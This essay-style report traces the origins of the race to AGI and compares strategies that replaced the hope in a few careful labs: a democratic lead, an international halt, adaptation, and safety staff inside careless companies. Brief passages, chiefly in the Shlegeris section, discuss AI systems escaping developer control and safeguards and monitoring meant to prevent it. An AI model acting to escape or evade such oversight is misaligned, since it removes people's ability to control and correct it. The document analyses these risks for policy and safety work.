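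Keep the Future Human, an online essay that opposes the race to AGI, describes the incentives behind it. Labour costs are a large part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year, and AGI could replace workers outright. A company that captured even a small part of those costs would earn trillions. Companies and governments also want the power to decide who may use AGI and for what.

These motives fit the companies that joined in 2023 better than they fit OpenAI. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015, seven years before anyone knew how many people would want a chatbot, and they mainly wanted to keep AGI away from Google. DeepMind's first serious rival came from people who shared its fears. Profit would probably have led to a race eventually, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI was founded.

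Even Google had two separate AI teams, DeepMind and Google Brain, for nine years before it merged them. At a book launch transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said the teams had competed and did not like each other. It is hard to see who could have united the whole field in a single project when one company took that long to unite its own researchers.

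Still, Mallaby leaves more room for individual choice than the word "crazy" suggests. In Faster, Please!'s *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby*, he says that until 2022 Hassabis was clearly the leader and could choose what to work on, which is how DeepMind was able to spend years on protein folding. After ChatGPT, everybody had to build a competitor. If Hassabis had that much freedom twelve years after founding DeepMind, different decisions by a few people might have delayed the race considerably, even if nobody could have prevented it for good.

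### OpenAI and "the Fall"

Those who call OpenAI's founding "the Fall" date the end of the hope to December 2015. The Hidden Forces podcast summary *Demis Hassabis and the Quest for Superintelligence* says that ChatGPT's release in 2022 "shattered what hopes remained". DeepMind's reaction fits the later date better. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that losing Sutskever to OpenAI bothered DeepMind a little, but that DeepMind was far ahead and did not really worry until ChatGPT.

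But OpenAI did much to bring that moment about. It published the scaling laws and built GPT-3, while DeepMind underestimated what scale could do and fell behind, according to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book. Hassabis and his colleagues had disparaged OpenAI's work as all brute force and no intelligence. Without OpenAI, Google might have spent several more years on games, proteins and unreleased chatbots.

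OpenAI's founding is therefore a good explanation of when the race began, but a weaker one of why there was more than one competitor, because Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind two years earlier and Google Brain already existed.

Some of the blame falls on Musk personally. In a passage quoted in the review, Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year after DeepMind rejected his bid, and that he would rather see AI go unbuilt than let someone else build it. Musk cited Hassabis's past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius* as evidence that Hassabis was one. But Altman proposed the new lab, and his argument that someone other than Google should build AI first did not depend on Musk's grudge.

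### Did safety advocates start the race?

Another explanation is that the people who worried most about AI helped to create the companies they now fear. In 2010, for example, Hassabis met Peter Thiel at the Singularity conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Mallaby says Hassabis caught Thiel's interest with a remark about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess, and pitched his company at Thiel's house the next day. Hassabis had "no plan B", since nobody else was willing to back an AI start-up whose first product was more than a decade away.

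Altman himself made this accusation on Twitter in February 2023, writing that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had an obvious motive to tease a critic, but his claim about DeepMind's funding is consistent with Mallaby's account.

Funders concerned about AI safety continued to support frontier labs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the funder, joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz backed Anthropic. The safety movement also supplied staff. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a post series by a co-author of the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, estimates that Anthropic now employs more than half of all AI safety talent, weighted by skill. In 2024 it had the largest share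 but not a majority. The writer concludes that the community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic". A commenter called this an exaggeration and pointed to the many other safety organisations.

Some critics in the field argue that MIRI set the pattern for the race by keeping its research closed and trusting nobody else to build superintelligence. MIRI never came close to building superintelligence itself, so any harm it did this way came through its example and the people it inspired.

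Safety advocates' money and contacts mattered most when AI labs had little of either. DeepMind might not have survived 2010 without Thiel's £1.4 million. By 2013 Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company, and by 2023 Microsoft was putting $10 billion into OpenAI. Safety advocates deserve some blame for how early the race started and for who was in it. If they had withdrawn in 2023, they would have hurt Anthropic but hardly slowed Microsoft, Google or Meta.

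### China

Competition with China is the explanation that fits the early dates worst. Altman's first email to Musk, in May 2015, was about Google. Musk brought up China's ambitions in July 2017, when OpenAI was 19 months old, and Google declared its "code red" in 2022 because of an American competitor. The LessWrong reviewer asks why people treat China as "anything more than a rationalization" for a competition they want for less noble reasons.

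It better explains why the race is hard to stop. Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause because he expected China to carry on, and the best Chinese models were only months behind. But he was also making an assumption about what China wants. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. In 2024 a US government commission on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

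Mallaby found some support for this view when he visited four Chinese cities in March 2026. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that friends from the Biden administration had said nobody in China would mention safety, but that academics and people at companies such as Huawei and Ant Group raised it unprompted (Ferriss, 2026, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*). Eight days of meetings arranged by a publisher are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would agree to. Mallaby accepts that China, like the United States, has both people who want to race and people who want to cooperate.

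Ferriss suggested that officials may dismiss talks with China because everybody wants to be first. Mallaby replied by describing a conversation with the head of an AI lab, whom he would not name. The lab head expected export controls to leak and Huawei to make good chips eventually, but thought it was enough to stay ahead until 2028, because by then AI would be writing its own successors and whoever was ahead would have won. This is close to the old idea of a singleton, with China as the rival, as Google was for OpenAI's founders.

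### Changes of mind, 2022 to 2026

Karnofsky's essays show how the role of the careful lab shrank. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (August 2022), he imagined a company called Magma that expected to build transformative AI within a year. He assumed that Magma had between six months and two years before anyone else was likely to deploy such a system, and asked how it should use the time.

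In June 2023, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, a successful and careful lab was one of four ways to help. The others were alignment research, standards with monitoring, and information security, and he warned that a careful lab might intensify the race. That October he wrote in *We're Not Ready* that the world would pause if it were up to him, though he was less sure that a partial pause would be good. (Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so his doubts about careful labs did not come from hostility to them.)

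MIRI changed more sharply. It had once planned to build Friendly AI itself, but by January 2024 it expected humanity to lose control of smarter-than-human AI and did not think research would prevent this in time. MIRI (2024) found "a glimmer of hope" in politics instead, because ChatGPT had made policymakers much more willing to discuss extinction.

The opening post of *Have we already lost?* reconstructs the plan that its writer and others were following in mid-2024:

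1. Buy time, mainly by persuading companies to promise that they would pause if their models became dangerous in specified ways.
2. Build AI that can do research but is not too powerful, and learn to align or control it well enough to make researchers two or three times as productive.
3. Use that extra work to solve the remaining technical and political problems.

Winning the race by many months and spending the lead on safety was only a "distant, dispreferred alternative". The writer admits that people put the least effort into the third step, and that many hoped to "wing it". One commenter recalled the plan as belonging to the people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and not to the whole field. The plan depended less than Karnofsky's 2022 scenario on one lab being far ahead, but it did depend on companies keeping their promises.

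By April 2026 the same writer thought that promises by individual companies were unlikely to hold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, many other companies' policies did not mention withdrawing a model, and Anthropic had since loosened its own. Progress in AI had also left less time than the plan needed, and the most ambitious safety research had not produced a breakthrough.

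Hassabis has also given up on confining frontier AI to a single lab. He now sees safety as a collective action problem that only governments can solve, according to the episode summary of Unsupervised Learning's *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*. Mallaby, the biographer, told Faster, Please! that Hassabis admitted to being optimistic without much objective reason.

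In October 2022, Mallaby supported American export controls in *The Washington Post* because he hoped they would deny China frontier models. Three and a half years later, he told Ferriss that the controls had not delivered the advantage he expected, and that he would accept looser ones if they helped to reach an agreement with China.

### What replaced the hope

Most of the people who gave up on confining frontier AI to a few careful companies have turned to one or more of four strategies. The table compares these strategies with the five premises of the original hope.

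| Strategy | Few can reach the frontier | They share the concern for safety | Their lead is long enough | They can trust or check one another | Their good intentions last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead for democracies | Kept, for states | Kept, for allied governments | Kept | Needed among allies | Kept, for governments |
| An international halt | Kept in part, because few can make the chips | Governments must share it; companies need not | Dropped | Kept, and extended to rival powers | Governments must keep to the treaty |
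| Adaptation | Dropped, except for a short period | Dropped for the followers | Kept, but society uses the time | Leaders must warn others | Mostly dropped |
| Safety staff inside the labs | Dropped | Needed only among some staff | Dropped | Research must pass between labs | Needed only among those staff |

### A lead for democracies

In October 2024 Dario Amodei proposed a strategy that he and the research organisation RAND called the "entente". A coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage" in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply of chips, scaling up quickly, and delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its rivals would be better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

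The idea that a coalition of states should lead in AI moves the old hope from companies to governments. The best argument for it is that somebody will probably build the most powerful AI, and an authoritarian government that built it might never lose power. A coalition with a comfortable lead could also take the time to be careful, as the founders of DeepMind had wanted to do.

Tegmark (2024) replied in *The Hopium Wars* that this would be a "suicide race" rather than an ordinary arms race that leaves the winner better off. He argued that both sides lose if either builds AGI, because it will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He also thought that an American attempt to win would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both countries would then cut corners.

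Tegmark would instead let every country develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular goals. Developers of AGI would have to wait until they could show in numbers that it was safe, just as builders of nuclear reactors must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in a million per year. He expects countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft. The comparison is weakest on military competition, the strongest argument for the entente, because no government fears that a rival will gain military dominance from an untested medicine.

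The disagreement depends largely on whether permanent authoritarianism or loss of control is more likely. People have much more reason to care who wins if they expect researchers to solve the control problem in time. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarianism much more likely, and that most people who worry about AI risk think the reverse.

Rendall and colleagues add two dangers that do not depend on this question. The United States might lose the race it started, or the race might lead to war. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a conflict believing they would win.

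The coalition would also have to stay united. The third part of *Have we already lost?* mentions that European countries had sent troops to Greenland to defend it against the United States. A commenter put the number at only about 200, but allies who need even a token force against one another are poorly placed to share the most powerful technology in the world. Amodei's plan of September 2026 still relies on democracies staying ahead, though he would now use that lead to slow down.

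### An international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want every country to stop trying to build superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody can make it safe with anything like present methods, whatever their motives and however long their lead. They suggest barring anyone from having more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 somewhat weaker chips, so the rule would cover even developers far smaller than the present leaders.

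This reverses Yudkowsky's position of 2008, when he thought a small team more practical than changing the politics of the whole world.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, recommends a delay. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Pethokoukis, writing in Faster, Please!, finds the economics absurd. In the scenario, the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. He is certain that the public would revolt before this happened. This is a good objection to the boom but a weaker one to the delay, since angry voters might well demand a delay.

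A halt would be easier to check than to sustain. Mallaby points out in his podcast interview that AI depends on data centres, which are huge and immovable, and whose exact locations governments know. But chips and training methods would keep improving unless the treaty also stopped that work, so a secret project would need less equipment each year. If the treaty collapsed after a decade, the race could resume with better hardware.

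Mallaby's own proposal to Ferriss is narrower. The United States and China would both keep powerful AI and deter each other from using it in war, but would cooperate to keep dangerous open-weight models away from criminals and terrorists. He compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let countries without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear power if they accepted inspections. His plan is another version of confinement, with two states in charge. China would have to restrain the open-weight developers that are now its main challenge to American companies.

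### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that the cost of developing any given AI ability falls, so many more developers can soon afford it. Stopping this spread, she says, would require increasingly intrusive control over who may use computers and for what. She wants society to prepare during the interval before an ability becomes widespread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer".

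The strongest point in favour of adaptation is that it can work even when confinement fails. Measured lags suggest a buffer of several months to a year for most abilities, and Anthropic's partners used such a buffer to repair software with Mythos Preview. Adaptation still benefits somewhat from having few leaders, because the buffer exists only while they are ahead and is useful only if they tell others what is coming.

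In February 2025, Hassabis asked how anyone could stop "bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends", Axios reported. A buffer of a year is too short for some dangers. Countermeasures against a new pathogen, for instance, could take longer. The strategy also doesn't address an AI that escapes its developer's control, which could happen at the leading lab before the buffer begins. Toner's essay was about misuse, so its strategy would have to be combined with something else to address loss of control.

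### Ten people on the inside

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, worried that too much safety thinking assumed "a responsible developer" with "a substantial lead". He plans instead for a careless company in a great hurry, whose leaders only claim to care about the danger and which has ten employees who take it seriously.

The ten have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and little political influence. Managers will reverse any measure that makes other people's work harder, so anything the ten introduce has to be undemanding enough that tolerating it is easier than firing them. They could collect evidence of danger, add safeguards that make it harder for an AI to escape, and try to produce a model trustworthy enough to help with the rest of the work. Researchers elsewhere could prepare methods for them that need few resources.

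Shlegeris's advice depends on whether the careless company is ahead of its competitors. If it is clearly ahead, the more responsible companies should perhaps put less effort into making their own models safe and more into research that the leader can adopt. If it is level with several others, its ten worried employees should concentrate on preventing a disaster there and leave general safety research to people at other companies.

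He mainly argues that ten people are much better than none. In the comments, a reader with experience at Google objected that there are "approximately zero useful things" that can be done without making someone's work harder, although monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact might come close. The reader also expected the ten to get about 0.3% of the computing power. Others warned that managers could keep the ten away from important information, stop hiring people like them, or move the most advanced work to a small trusted group.

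One reader asked whether this meant that fewer safety staff should resign in protest. Shlegeris replied that he usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff. Amodei and his colleagues, by contrast, left OpenAI in 2020 and started a competitor. Staff who stay don't add another lab to the race, but they may make a careless company look more responsible than it is, and they have to work on the company's terms.

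### Who still defends a few leading labs?

A few researchers still think that someone must build a friendly superintelligence before anyone builds an unfriendly one. They argue that even a successful treaty only buys time, and that the problem ultimately needs a technical solution. But they no longer insist that one particular group should win, and want researchers to work together on that solution as fast as possible.

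Having few developers, even untrustworthy ones, can also make AI easier to regulate. A government can inspect a handful of enormous data centres more easily than thousands of small ones, which is one reason Mallaby is fairly optimistic about regulation. Inspection works as long as dangerous models need such centres, but it does not help with a model that anyone can download and run on modest equipment.

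The most direct defence of the old hope now rests on Anthropic's progress. In 2024, according to *Have we already lost?*, many people doubted that the company could keep up with richer competitors, let alone enter the period of superintelligence with a lead of six months to a year. By April 2026 it was competing with OpenAI despite having less computing power, while xAI and Meta seemed to be struggling despite having more than Anthropic. *Have we already lost?* therefore considers plans that rely on an Anthropic lead "substantially more plausible" than before. Mallaby expects such a lead to grow as models write their own successors.

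The same writer acknowledges the danger of relying on Anthropic, which could be wrong about important safety questions or let profit and status distort its judgement. Anthropic also did not yet have a clear lead in November 2026, when OpenAI's best public model was still roughly level with its own.
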